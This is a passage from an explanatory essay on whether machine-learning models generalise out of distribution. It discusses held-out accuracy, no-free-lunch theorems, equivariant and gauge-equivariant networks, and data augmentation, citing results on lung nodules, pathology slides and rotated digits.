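# Do learned models generalise only under narrow transformations? Out-of-distribution robustness as a test of understanding

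## What it means to generalise to a new domain

A machine-learning model generalises when it gives right answers on inputs that were not among its training examples. Some of these inputs closely resemble the examples, while others come from a different camera, hospital or country. Researchers call a model robust out of distribution when it stays accurate on the second kind. Engineers care about this because deployed models receive such inputs all the time. Teachers similarly set unfamiliar problems to find out whether a pupil has understood a lesson, which is why people often take a model's failures on new inputs as a sign that it has not understood.

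Rotating a CT scan of a lung by ninety degrees, or flipping it left to right, does not change whether it shows a tumour. Quanta Magazine's *An Idea From Physics Helps AI See in Higher Dimensions* describes how the computer scientist Taco Cohen and his colleagues in Amsterdam built this assumption into the structure of a tumour-detecting neural network (the property is called equivariance), so that the network need not learn it from large numbers of rotated and flipped examples. Suppose a doctor redraws the scan as a line sketch, or describes it over the telephone as a small nodule with ragged edges near the top of the right lung. A colleague would understand that the scan, the sketch and the description all refer to the same tumour. Nothing in the network's design covers the sketch, and the network cannot take the description as input at all. Cohen acknowledged that the designer has to know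 the structure of the data in advance, and that the networks do not discover symmetries on their own.

### Distributions and domains

A model's training distribution is the process that produced its training examples, described by how often it yields each kind of input and which answer goes with it. Engineers usually hold back some examples as a test set. A test set from the same process is in-distribution, and the model's score on it is its held-out accuracy. An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when that process would rarely or never produce it. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes the condition for whole datasets as $\mathcal{D}^{tr}(X,Y) \neq \mathcal{D}^{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the inputs, $Y$ is the answers, and the superscripts mark training and test.

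A domain is a setting with its own data distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying changes in distribution, treats a training distribution as a mixture of domains in certain proportions. If three hospitals supply the training scans, each hospital is a domain. The proportions may later change, so that a hospital that supplied a tenth of the training scans supplies most of the new ones. Or the new scans may come from a fourth hospital, and the model then has to generalise to a domain absent from its training data. Domains can also differ much more than two hospitals do. In one older dataset, models have to recognise objects in photographs after training on cartoons and other stylised pictures.

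Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data, so the same input can be out-of-distribution for one model and not for another. For years researchers tested image models on photographs with added blur or noise, because the standard training sets contained clean pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now learn from images gathered across the web, where blur and noise are common. A good score on the old test may therefore reflect familiarity with these distortions. The paper introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and estimates how far each test is from a large web dataset. The estimated distance was about 40 for the old test and about 70 for the new one.

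The question is harder to settle for language models because developers train them in several stages, first on a huge body of text and later on instructions and human preferences, and often do not disclose the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may be similar to text from the first stage but unlike the examples in the instruction stage. They argue that a model that fails on this request has failed to follow an instruction, but may still know how to program.

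### Four kinds of novelty

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD) does not specify what has changed. Some standard terms are more specific. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not, while concept shift means that the rule itself changes. Other terms are used inconsistently, so plainer categories are more useful here. For example, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and answers, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it for changes in an instruction or mechanism that may not be visible in the input.

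| What is new | With lung scans | With addition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the examples | Another scan from the same hospital | Another pair of numbers from the same exercise book |
| The domain | A scan from a hospital with different equipment | Sums from shop receipts |
| The presentation | The same scan as a line sketch or a description in words | The same sum with letters standing for the digits |
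| The task | Deciding whether a rib is broken | Addition in base 9 |

A re-representation changes a problem's notation, names or medium but preserves its structure and correct answer. A new task is a different problem, though it can look like an old one. For example, the sum of 7 and 5 is written 13 in base 9, so a model that answers 12 has got a new problem wrong rather than failed to recognise a familiar one.

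The rotated scan, like the sketch, keeps its correct answer. But rotations form a known family, which matters for engineering because a programmer can specify all of them in one line, as turning every point of the image through some angle. A rotation is therefore a symmetry transformation, a change from a known family that leaves the right answer the same or alters it in a known way. No comparable formula leads from a scan to its description, since two radiologists would choose different words and both could be right. Yet in the standard vocabulary, a new hospital, a rotation and a new notation can all be called covariate shift, and a study that reports only "OOD accuracy" may be about any of them.

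### What a held-out score is worth

An opinion poll in Leeds, properly done, is good evidence about Leeds. Held-out accuracy has the same standing. Learning theory makes this exact with a theorem from the 1980s, which Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate. Suppose a learner chooses a rule from some class of rules, one of which is correct, and let $d$ measure how flexible the class is. If the learner sees at least

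$$m \ge \frac{C\,d}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

random examples, where $C$ is a constant, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in the class that fits all of them will be wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new cases. The guarantee is strong, and it holds for new cases from the same distribution only.

Aaronson and colleagues use an example to show that a high held-out score guarantees little about data from a different source. Imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It may have learned to tell cats from dogs in general, or it may have learned a rule that does so when the pixel is red and swaps the two answers when it is not. Every held-out photograph from the same source also has the red pixel, so the two rules earn identical scores however many photographs are tested. If the pixel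 is changed to yellow, the first rule still works, while the second calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Aaronson and colleagues grant that nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the held-out score provides no grounds for that expectation.

Data from hospitals contain real versions of the red pixel. One task in *WILDS* is to decide whether a small tile from a microscope slide of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a standard network on slides from three hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of held-out tiles from those hospitals and on 70.3% of tiles from another hospital, where guessing would give 50%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the held-out tiles come from the same thirty slides as the training tiles, so the first figure is inflated. The second may slightly understate how well the network generalises, because the new hospital's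 slides could be harder to read.

Newer and much larger models have not removed the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences between medical centres in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol, and these leave traces in what a model computes from a slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten large models of tissue images. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews the study, the internal features of all but one model could be used to predict the medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy. That would be harmless by itself, since a doctor may also notice which laboratory stained a slide, but misclassified samples tended to be confused with others from the same centre. A later analysis of 20 models, also reviewed in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*,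 found none fully robust, though models with more training data tended to do better.

A high held-out score alone supports no conclusion about how a model will do in a new domain, with a new presentation or on a new task. For new domains, two facts give some reason for optimism. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that accuracy inside and outside the training distribution is often strongly correlated across models, so the model that does better inside it is often better outside it too. The drops in *WILDS* are also a selected sample, because Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that hurt performance and left out several realistic ones that did little damage, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. Neither fact gives reason to expect that a ranking of models on scans would hold for sketches or sentences.

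### Why every learner needs assumptions

If data from one source cannot settle what happens elsewhere, generalising must also depend on something other than data. The best-known statement of this is the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example. Each morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories. Whatever a method guesses on a given morning, the oatmeal could turn out either way. Every method therefore makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The average error rate is one half for every method, so by this measure, expecting tomorrow to be like today does no better than expecting the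 opposite.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every possible history equal weight, which assumes that past observations carry no information about the next one. Nobody could learn anything in a world like that, and they see no reason to grant the assumption. The weaker result that remains is still important. Any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well, so every such learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of continuing a pattern over others. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that a learner's performance depends on how well this bias matches the problems it faces.

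These leanings may not need to be very special. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets from very different fields share a great deal of simple structure and that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions. They fed tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into networks designed for images, and the networks still learned from them. Even untrained language models with random connections favoured simpler sequences of numbers. This is a good answer to anyone who cites no-free-lunch theorems as proof that a single kind of model cannot learn many kinds of thing. The paper does not address the problem of new presentations, and is not meant to. It distinguishes between problems that a learner cannot learn and unfamiliar inputs on which an otherwise successful model fails.

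Simplicity also depends on the terms used to describe the world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour, "grue", which describes a thing that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". The second looks simpler to us, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would need the complicated definition for "green". Aaronson and colleagues answer that a learner receives the world already divided into features and should prefer rules that use few of them. They prove that such a rule, given enough examples, carries over to any new distribution that matches the old one on the features used by the learned rule and the true rule, even if other features change. The theorem therefore covers a change in a corner pixel if the network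 ignores that pixel, but not if the network uses it. It is hard to see how the theorem could apply to a move from scans to sentences, where the old features are absent.

*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) gives a small example of how generalisation can depend on an assumption built into the network. The task is to copy a five-digit binary number. Training uses the sixteen even numbers, which all end in 0, and the test uses the sixteen odd ones. People copy the odd numbers without trouble. A plain network learned the training set perfectly but got 12% of the test right, because the input for the last digit had always been zero and training had never adjusted the connections leading from it. When the researchers forced the network to use the same connections at every position, it scored 100%. The training examples were the same in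 both runs, and the improvement came from the researchers' assumption that a digit behaves the same way in every position.

They add a thought experiment in which arbitrary symbols, different at each position, replace the digits, and the order of the output is shuffled, so that "!h\*7@" has to become "8j?:y". They expect that people would then find an unseen symbol much harder too, because the correspondence that made copying obvious would be hidden. They did not test this, but if they are right, people's easy success with the odd numbers also depends on assumptions that fit one presentation better than another.

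It is therefore useful to ask which assumptions a model has and where they came from. Its designers may have built them in, as with the shared connections, or it may have learned them from training data that contained the relevant variations. Outsiders often cannot inspect a large language model's training data, so they may be unable to tell whether a presentation is new to the model or appeared thousands of times in training.

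### Three claims

A popular view of learned models conflates three claims that need different evidence: that the models cope with rotated pictures, that they break down when someone rewrites the problem, and that this shows they never understood it.

- Claim A: models generalise under symmetry transformations, such as rotations and reflections, that designers built in or that the training data displayed.
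- Claim B: models fail under re-representations that people treat as the same task.
- Claim C: such failures show that models do not understand the task, or at least that they do not generalise in the way people assume.

Claim A is the easiest to check, since an experimenter who knows the training data can transform the inputs and count the errors. Testing Claim B requires giving both models and people the same problems in two presentations. If people also fail on the rewritten problems, we learn little about what is peculiar to models.

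Claim C is an inference with a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that people who judge a machine by human standards will often misjudge what it can do next. This follows if *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) is right that people tend to form sparse abstractions and carry them to new domains by analogy, while statistical systems extend patterns in their data and fail when a task lies too far from it. The strong form, that the machine does not understand, needs further support because failure can have other causes. A cook who cannot read Cyrillic will fail with a Russian recipe even though she can cook. Success can also mislead, since a model may do well in a second notation only because that notation was common in its training data.

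## Symmetry built into the network: rotations, reflections and curved surfaces

Claim A, that models generalise under rotations and reflections, is safest when the symmetry is built into the network rather than learned in training. Designers can structure a network so that rotating the input either rotates the output or leaves it unchanged, whatever weights the network learns. Because this property is proved from the network's design rather than measured on a test set, we can state exactly which transformations it covers.

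### Groups and orbits

The theorem concerns sets of changes called groups. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, start from the symmetries of an object, which are the changes that leave it as it was. One symmetry followed by another is also a symmetry, each can be undone by a symmetry, and doing nothing counts as one too. Any set of changes with these properties is a group. For example, rotations of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Combining any of these rotations gives another of the four, so two turns of 270 degrees make 540, which is equivalent to 180.

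The orbit of an input $x$ under a group $G$ is the set of results from applying every member of $G$ to $x$, written $\{gx : g \in G\}$. Under quarter-turns, a photograph of a teapot has an orbit of four pictures, while a blank white square has an orbit of one because each turn leaves it unchanged.

A function $f$ is invariant under the group if

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \in G,$$

so that it gives a single answer for the whole orbit. A verdict on whether a scan shows a tumour should behave like this. If the network instead draws the tumour's outline, the outline should turn when the scan turns. A function of that kind is equivariant:

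$$f(gx) = g' f(x),$$

where $g'$ is a change to the output that depends only on $g$. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing.

Cohen and Welling want the layers inside a network to be equivariant, even when the final answer should be invariant. If an early layer detected two eyes, a nose and a mouth but gave the same output regardless of each part's position or orientation, later layers could not distinguish a face from the same parts scattered about the picture. An equivariant layer preserves this information, so later layers can use it to recognise the face.

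### From sliding filters to turning ones

Ordinary convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, already have one symmetry built in. A filter is a small grid of numbers. The network lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and does the same again, writing each sum into a new grid, the feature map. Because the same filter visits every position, moving a cat three pixels to the right moves its trace in the feature map three pixels to the right. If $L_t$ stands for a shift by $t$, $f$ for the picture and $\psi$ for the filter,

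$$[L_t f] \star \psi = L_t [f \star \psi].$$

Strictly, this holds only for an infinite image. *HexaConv* (2018) notes that real networks are only locally equivariant to shifts, because their images have edges.

Nothing similar holds for rotations. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated picture gives the same map as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the result. When a picture is turned on its side, a filter for vertical edges therefore detects the edges that were originally horizontal. An ordinary network can work around this with a copy of the filter for each orientation, but it has to learn every copy from the data.

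Cohen and Welling's group convolution makes the copies automatically. The network learns one filter, and the program turns it and slides all the turned versions over the picture:

$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{y} f(y)\, \psi(g^{-1} y).$$

Here $y$ runs over the pixels and $g$ over every combination of a shift and a quarter-turn, so the output has four numbers at each position, one per orientation. A two-by-two patch is enough to show what happens. Take the filter and the patch

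$$\psi = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The filter responds to patches that are bright on the left and dark on the right, and $x$ is such a patch. The table gives the responses of the filter and its three rotated copies.

| Patch | Filter as learned | Turned 90° clockwise | Turned 180° | Turned 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
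| $x$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x$ turned 90° clockwise | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| $x$ with its two lower pixels swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the patch moves the four responses one place along, which is equivariance. Their maximum stays at 2, which is invariance. Any filter would show the same pattern, trained or not. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network for microscope slides that keeps four orientation channels through all its layers and pools them only at the end, to give one prediction per slide image.

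Deeper layers receive input with four orientation channels, so their filters must also have four. Rotating such a filter means rotating each of its grids and shifting them one channel along. Designers can then stack any number of layers without breaking the symmetry. Adding reflections raises the number of channels from four to eight. Cohen and Welling's networks had an error rate of 2.28% on a standard set of rotated handwritten digits, the best result at the time.

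### Where the guarantee ends

Swapping the patch's two lower pixels gives a bright diagonal. No information is lost, because a second swap restores the original, and a person who knew about the swap would have no trouble with it. But all four versions of the filter now give 0, as they would for a blank patch. No quarter-turn takes a bright left edge to a diagonal, so the diagonal belongs to a different orbit and the theorem doesn't cover it. The network may learn another filter that detects diagonals, but only from examples.

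The designer could add the swap to the group, but the network would then distinguish fewer images. Quarter-turns and the swap together generate all 24 rearrangements of the four pixels. A network invariant under all of them cannot tell an edge from a diagonal, and with black and white pixels it can only count the white ones. A designer who builds in a symmetry assumes that some difference does not matter, so adding many symmetries to guard against unforeseen changes would leave a network that distinguishes hardly anything. The sketch of a lung scan also lies outside the scan's orbit, and in that case nobody has a group to add.

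Cohen, Weiler and colleagues (2019), in *Gauge Equivariant Convolutional Networks and the Icosahedral CNN*, tested the guarantee on handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces that sixty rotations map onto itself. They trained the networks on digits in one orientation only. A standard convolutional network scored 99.29% on digits in that orientation and 25.50% on digits turned by the sixty rotations. The equivariant network scored 99.43% on both.

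The equivariant network's accuracy fell to 69.99% on rotations by arbitrary angles, which its design did not cover. That was still far better than the standard network's 16.20%, presumably because any rotation is fairly close to one of the sixty the design did cover. After training on arbitrary rotations, the equivariant network reached 99.31%. A slower network, designed for every rotation of a sphere, reached 99.38% without seeing any rotations in training. The digits were the same throughout, so how hard a rotation was depended on what the designers had assumed and what the training set contained.

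### Curved surfaces

The icosahedron was a manageable stand-in for the harder problem of learning on curved surfaces, such as the globe in weather maps or the irregular surface of the heart in scans. Even the sliding filter of an ordinary network is hard to apply to these surfaces.

Quanta Magazine illustrates the problem with curved surfaces using a filter that looks for a dark blob on the left and a light blob on the right. On a flat page, the filter stays the right way up wherever it slides. On a globe, if it slides halfway round the equator, the dark blob is still on the left, but if it slides to the same spot over the North Pole, it arrives upside down, with the dark blob on the right. The filter isn't twisted on either route, so the surface doesn't determine which way up it should be. Unless that is settled, the network cannot look for the same pattern everywhere.

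Some earlier methods avoided the question of how to orient a filter by using only filters that look the same from every side, like the rings of a target. These filters cannot distinguish directions. In the digit test, a network restricted to them scored 97.81%, compared with 99.43% for the full design.

Cohen and colleagues kept directional filters and borrowed the idea of a gauge from physics. A gauge assigns each point of a surface a local frame, which defines forward and sideways there. East and north make a familiar gauge on the Earth, but it fails at the North Pole, where every direction is south. No smooth gauge covers a whole sphere, so mathematicians use overlapping patches, each with its own frame. The choice of frame is arbitrary, like the choice between yards and metres when measuring a football pitch.

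A gauge-equivariant layer works as follows. At a point $p$, the network picks a frame and lays the filter down in it. The features at neighbouring points are numbers that refer to their own frames, so the network carries each one along the shortest path to $p$ and rewrites it in the frame there. It then multiplies by the filter and adds up, as in ordinary convolution. If the designer had picked a frame at $p$ that differed by a rotation $g$, the sum should come out as the same quantity written in the other frame. This happens only if the filter $K$ obeys the constraint

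$$K(g^{-1}v) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g^{-1})\, K(v)\, \rho_{\text{in}}(g),$$

where $v$ is a position relative to $p$, and $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ are the rules by which the incoming and outgoing numbers change when the frame turns.

For a quantity without a direction, such as temperature, the numbers do not depend on the frame. If the input and output are both directionless, the constraint becomes $K(g^{-1}v) = K(v)$, which forces the filter to be ring-like. Giving the features directions removes this restriction. On the icosahedron, each feature has six orientation channels, and turning the frame by a sixth of a circle shifts the numbers by one channel. This works like the two-by-two example, except that the frame turns and the picture stays still. *Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs* (de Haan, Weiler and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to general meshes, the surfaces made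 of small polygons that computer graphics uses to represent arbitrary shapes.

Unlike rotation or reflection, bending a surface can change the straight-line distance between two points on it, but it preserves the distance along the surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube shortens the straight line between two dots on it, but the path between them along the paper stays the same length. Human skin behaves in much the same way. When someone lifts a leg, the foot moves closer to the chest, but the distance between them along the skin hardly changes.

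The computer scientist Michael Bronstein and his collaborators used this in 2015, with a filter shaped like a spider's web that they could press against a surface without creasing it. According to Quanta Magazine, their network recognised a standing figure as the same object when its leg was raised, after roughly half an hour of training on about 100 shapes. A network that measures everything along the surface can recognise the new pose because those measurements barely change when the leg moves. For the same reason, it would be poor at telling whether the leg is up or down.

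Real bodies only approximately preserve these surface distances. *Learning shape correspondence with anisotropic convolutional neural networks* (2016), which matches points on one person's body to points on another's, lists stretching, missing parts and "topological noise" as the hard cases. Such noise could arise when a hand resting on a hip fuses with it in the scan. This creates a shortcut between the hand and hip, which changes distances all along the arm. The network learned from examples how to handle difficult deformations, because designers can write rules for them only to a limited extent.

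### The lung and climate results

Two results made these designs known outside the field, and the better known concerns lung scans. In *3D G-CNNs for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Winkels and Cohen (2018) worked on one stage of a detection system. Another program has already marked suspicious spots, and the network classifies each as a nodule (a small growth, sometimes cancerous) or a false alarm. They trained an ordinary network and several equivariant ones on 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 spots. The score is the share of nodules a network finds, averaged over seven permitted false-alarm rates.

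| Training examples | Ordinary network | Network equivariant to the rotations of a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.252 | 0.562 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 0.767 |
| 3,000 | 0.791 | 0.830 |
| 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.873 |

The famous claim that the equivariant network needed a tenth of the data comes from comparing it with an ordinary network trained on ten times as many examples. With 30 examples, the equivariant network slightly beat the ordinary network with 300, but with larger training sets it did slightly worse than the ordinary network with ten times as many. The comparison was fair because the ordinary network had also trained on rotated and reflected copies of its examples, and both networks had roughly the same number of adjustable parameters. When both had the same amount of data, the equivariant network's advantage shrank from 0.31 with 30 examples to 0.03 with 30,000.

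Quanta Magazine reports that a standard convolutional network detected tropical cyclones with 74% accuracy in 2017, a network designed for spheres reached 94%, and the gauge network reached 97.9%. These figures match those in Cohen and colleagues' paper, but "detected" slightly overstates the result. The task was to label every point on a map of simulated weather as cyclone, atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) or background, and 97.9% is the accuracy for the cyclone class. Cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe, so a network that mislabels a few per cent of the background as cyclone may mark more false cyclone points than real ones.

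Cohen and colleagues call mean average precision, which penalises false alarms, a more appropriate measure. The gauge network scored 0.759 out of 1 on this measure, while a simpler version that discarded orientation after each layer scored 0.686, although the two had almost the same accuracy. The paper does not report mean average precision for the two older systems, so it is unknown how much the gauge network improved on them by this measure.

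In both cases people supplied the symmetry. Radiologists know that a nodule can point in any direction, and everyone knows that the Earth is round. Cohen told Quanta Magazine that physicists can likewise use gauge networks for space-time because Einstein had already worked out its structure.

### Built-in symmetry against more data

A simpler option is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples. It works with any architecture, and some prominent systems have moved towards it. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026). The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) connects doubts about equivariance with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson",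 the thesis that hand-built knowledge brings quick gains but loses in the long run to general methods with more computing power.

The shrinking advantage in the lung study fits this thesis. A shortage of data is only one reason to build in a symmetry, however, and Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, separated it from the cost of computing. Their task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. On small datasets the equivariant model was much better, but augmentation closed the gap when the standard model went through the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the error for the same amount of computation $C$. The fitted curves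 were

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

If extrapolated, the curves would meet at around $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain for this estimate to be reliable. The experiments stopped at $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. Brehmer and colleagues also used theoretical operation counts, and two models with equal counts could differ tenfold in actual running time.

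Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a result more favourable to equivariance. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The equivariant designs improved faster as computing power grew, so the gap widened, whether computing power was measured by training hours or by theoretical operation count. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefit. This is the most direct evidence against the bitter lesson here, though the models were small enough to fit on a single graphics processor and the competing designs differed in more than their symmetry. In a cleaner comparison within one design, richer directional features also gave faster improvement.

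Forces on atoms obey rotational symmetry exactly, but photographs do not, because most are taken upright. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built quarter-turn symmetry into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and compared it with the original on nine image collections. When both were trained from scratch, the version with built-in symmetry was 10.26 percentage points more accurate on average. Its lead shrank by almost ten points with every tenfold increase in training images, and would disappear at about 267,000 images. When both were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the original was ahead by 2.84 points. But the original also had six times as many parameters, so this result does not show that symmetry reduces accuracy in networks of equal size.

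Oddly, symmetry helped most in the same study where the pictures were least symmetrical. The gain was 27.87 points on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright, and 1.85 on microscope slides of tissue, which have no right way up. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that equivariance makes up for scarce data and that the symmetry of the dataset does not predict where it helps. The slides were also the largest of the nine collections, so the low gain there could be due to size alone. Augmentation with quarter-turns made the original network 7.71 points worse, so the two methods are not interchangeable on upright pictures. A network trained on turned copies has to learn to classify sideways and upside-down aircraft. The equivariant version could still use orientation in its last layer, and it lost accuracy when the researchers removed that information by averaging.

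*The Symmetry Budget* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart to the break-even point. In an idealised setting where the data break a cyclic symmetry in no particular pattern, full equivariance is best below a critical number of examples and no equivariance is best above it. When the departure from symmetry has a pattern, partial equivariance can be best. Photographs may be such a case. *Quick ViTs* (2025) describes vision transformers whose early layers are equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections and whose later layers can use the fact that ImageNet pictures are upright. These matched or beat ordinary vision transformers with less computation. Efficiency is also the main benefit in *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025), where building mirror symmetry into standard image networks roughly halves both their parameters and their operations.

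These comparisons do not all agree on when building in symmetry helps. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* cites work in which augmentation was more accurate on small datasets and built-in equivariance improved faster as data grew, the reverse of what happened with photographs. Both the method of building in the symmetry and the kind of data were different, so a general rule in either direction looks premature. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, the molecular-modelling researcher chaitjo argues that equivariance remains relevant for simulating molecules and predicting their properties, but that researchers will probably abandon it in favour of scale in models that generate new molecules.

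Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a network treats every orientation alike, which matters to physicists. Risi Kondor, who studies equivariant networks, told Quanta Magazine that a video site can live with a network that is worse at recognising upside-down cats, but a physicist cannot accept one that misidentifies a force field because of its orientation. Augmentation does not make the symmetry exact. In the small experiments of *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), training on copies from the whole group closed the gap in accuracy, but the symmetry remained approximate. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a controlled task in which augmentation during training failed to reach a target that an equivariant network reached with the same information. The ordinary network matched the equivariant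 one when its answers were averaged over the whole orbit of each test input. In that simple setup the average is itself an invariant function, so averaging in effect put the symmetry back by hand.

Training on part of a group is a harder test, and *Exact equivariance* points out that a plain network has no built-in way to handle orientations missing from its training data. Transformers are a partial exception. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small ones to classify three-dimensional shapes made of points, using a limited number of transformed copies. The models learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of size from few copies, and this carried over to larger transformations than any in training. They needed many more copies for stretching and shearing, which change angles, and still did worse.

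The difference probably lies in the transformer's arithmetic, which suits rotations even though it wasn't designed for them. A transformer compares points by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results, which in the simplest case gives the inner product $x \cdot y$. Rotating both points leaves the inner product unchanged, since $(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x \cdot y$ for any rotation $R$, but shearing them does not. In a model trained on rotated shapes, Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that these comparisons hardly changed as the shape turned.

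## Invariance learned from examples: pose, noise and outline

Most image models have no rotation symmetry built in. Their designers rely on training examples to produce the same behaviour. This approach covers more kinds of change than group theory, since nobody has to write a formula for fog or a cartoonist's style. But no theorem gives the limits of the learned invariance, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

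### What transformed copies can teach

With data augmentation, a program draws a random change $g$ each time an example comes up in training, applies it to the picture and keeps the old label. Training then looks for a function $f$ that makes the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}\big[\ell(f(g x_i),\, y_i)\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ is its label, $\ell$ measures the error, and $p$ gives the frequency of each change. Built-in invariance holds for every picture and every $g$ in the group, whereas the formula above rewards invariance only for pictures in the training set and only for changes that $p$ produces. Whether the network is also invariant for other pictures or other changes depends on its inductive bias.

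In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72 degrees either way against a random checkerboard background. They left out the 9 because it looks like a 6 when turned upside down. Accuracy was highest for rotations within the training range and dropped sharply beyond it. They note that augmentation works best when the training transformations evenly cover all those in the test, which is impossible if the available examples come from a limited range.

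Their alternative is for the network to learn the rotation itself. An encoder $f_E$ converts the picture into a list of 70 numbers, and a matrix $\varphi$ acts on the list. Applying $\varphi$ once corresponds to turning the picture by 36 degrees. In training, the program knows how far it has turned each picture, so it can take two copies of a digit, turned by $k_1$ and $k_2$ steps, and undo both turns:

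$$Z_1 = \varphi^{-k_1} f_E(x_1), \qquad Z_2 = \varphi^{-k_2} f_E(x_2).$$

Training brings $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ close together and fits a classifier that identifies the digit from $Z_1$. At test time the program isn't given the picture's rotation, so it tries all ten possibilities and keeps the one that best matches a stored collection of digits in their standard pose.

This method can go beyond the training range because it can apply $\varphi$ repeatedly. Small turns are enough to fit $\varphi$, and applying it four times then gives a turn of 144 degrees, which never occurred in training. Accuracy was nearly the same at every angle, even when the network learned $\varphi$ from scratch. After training on digits shifted either sideways or vertically, the network also recognised most digits shifted in both directions.

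The designers still supplied the knowledge that the change repeats and eventually returns to its starting point. The digits were also very simple images, and Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such methods work out of distribution on large, complex datasets.

### New objects in familiar poses

Augmentation is also limited by which objects it covers. Suppose a training set shows cars from every side but chairs only from the front. The network may learn a separate detector for each view of a car, all connected to the label "car". These detectors would let it fit the training set perfectly, but they wouldn't help it recognise a chair from behind.

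Spandan Madan and colleagues studied such missing combinations of category and viewpoint in 2022. Convolutional networks did much better on them when training included more of the other combinations, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. Networks that learned category and viewpoint separately also did better than networks that used shared layers for both. In the networks that generalised, some units responded to a category from any viewpoint, and others responded to a viewpoint for any category.

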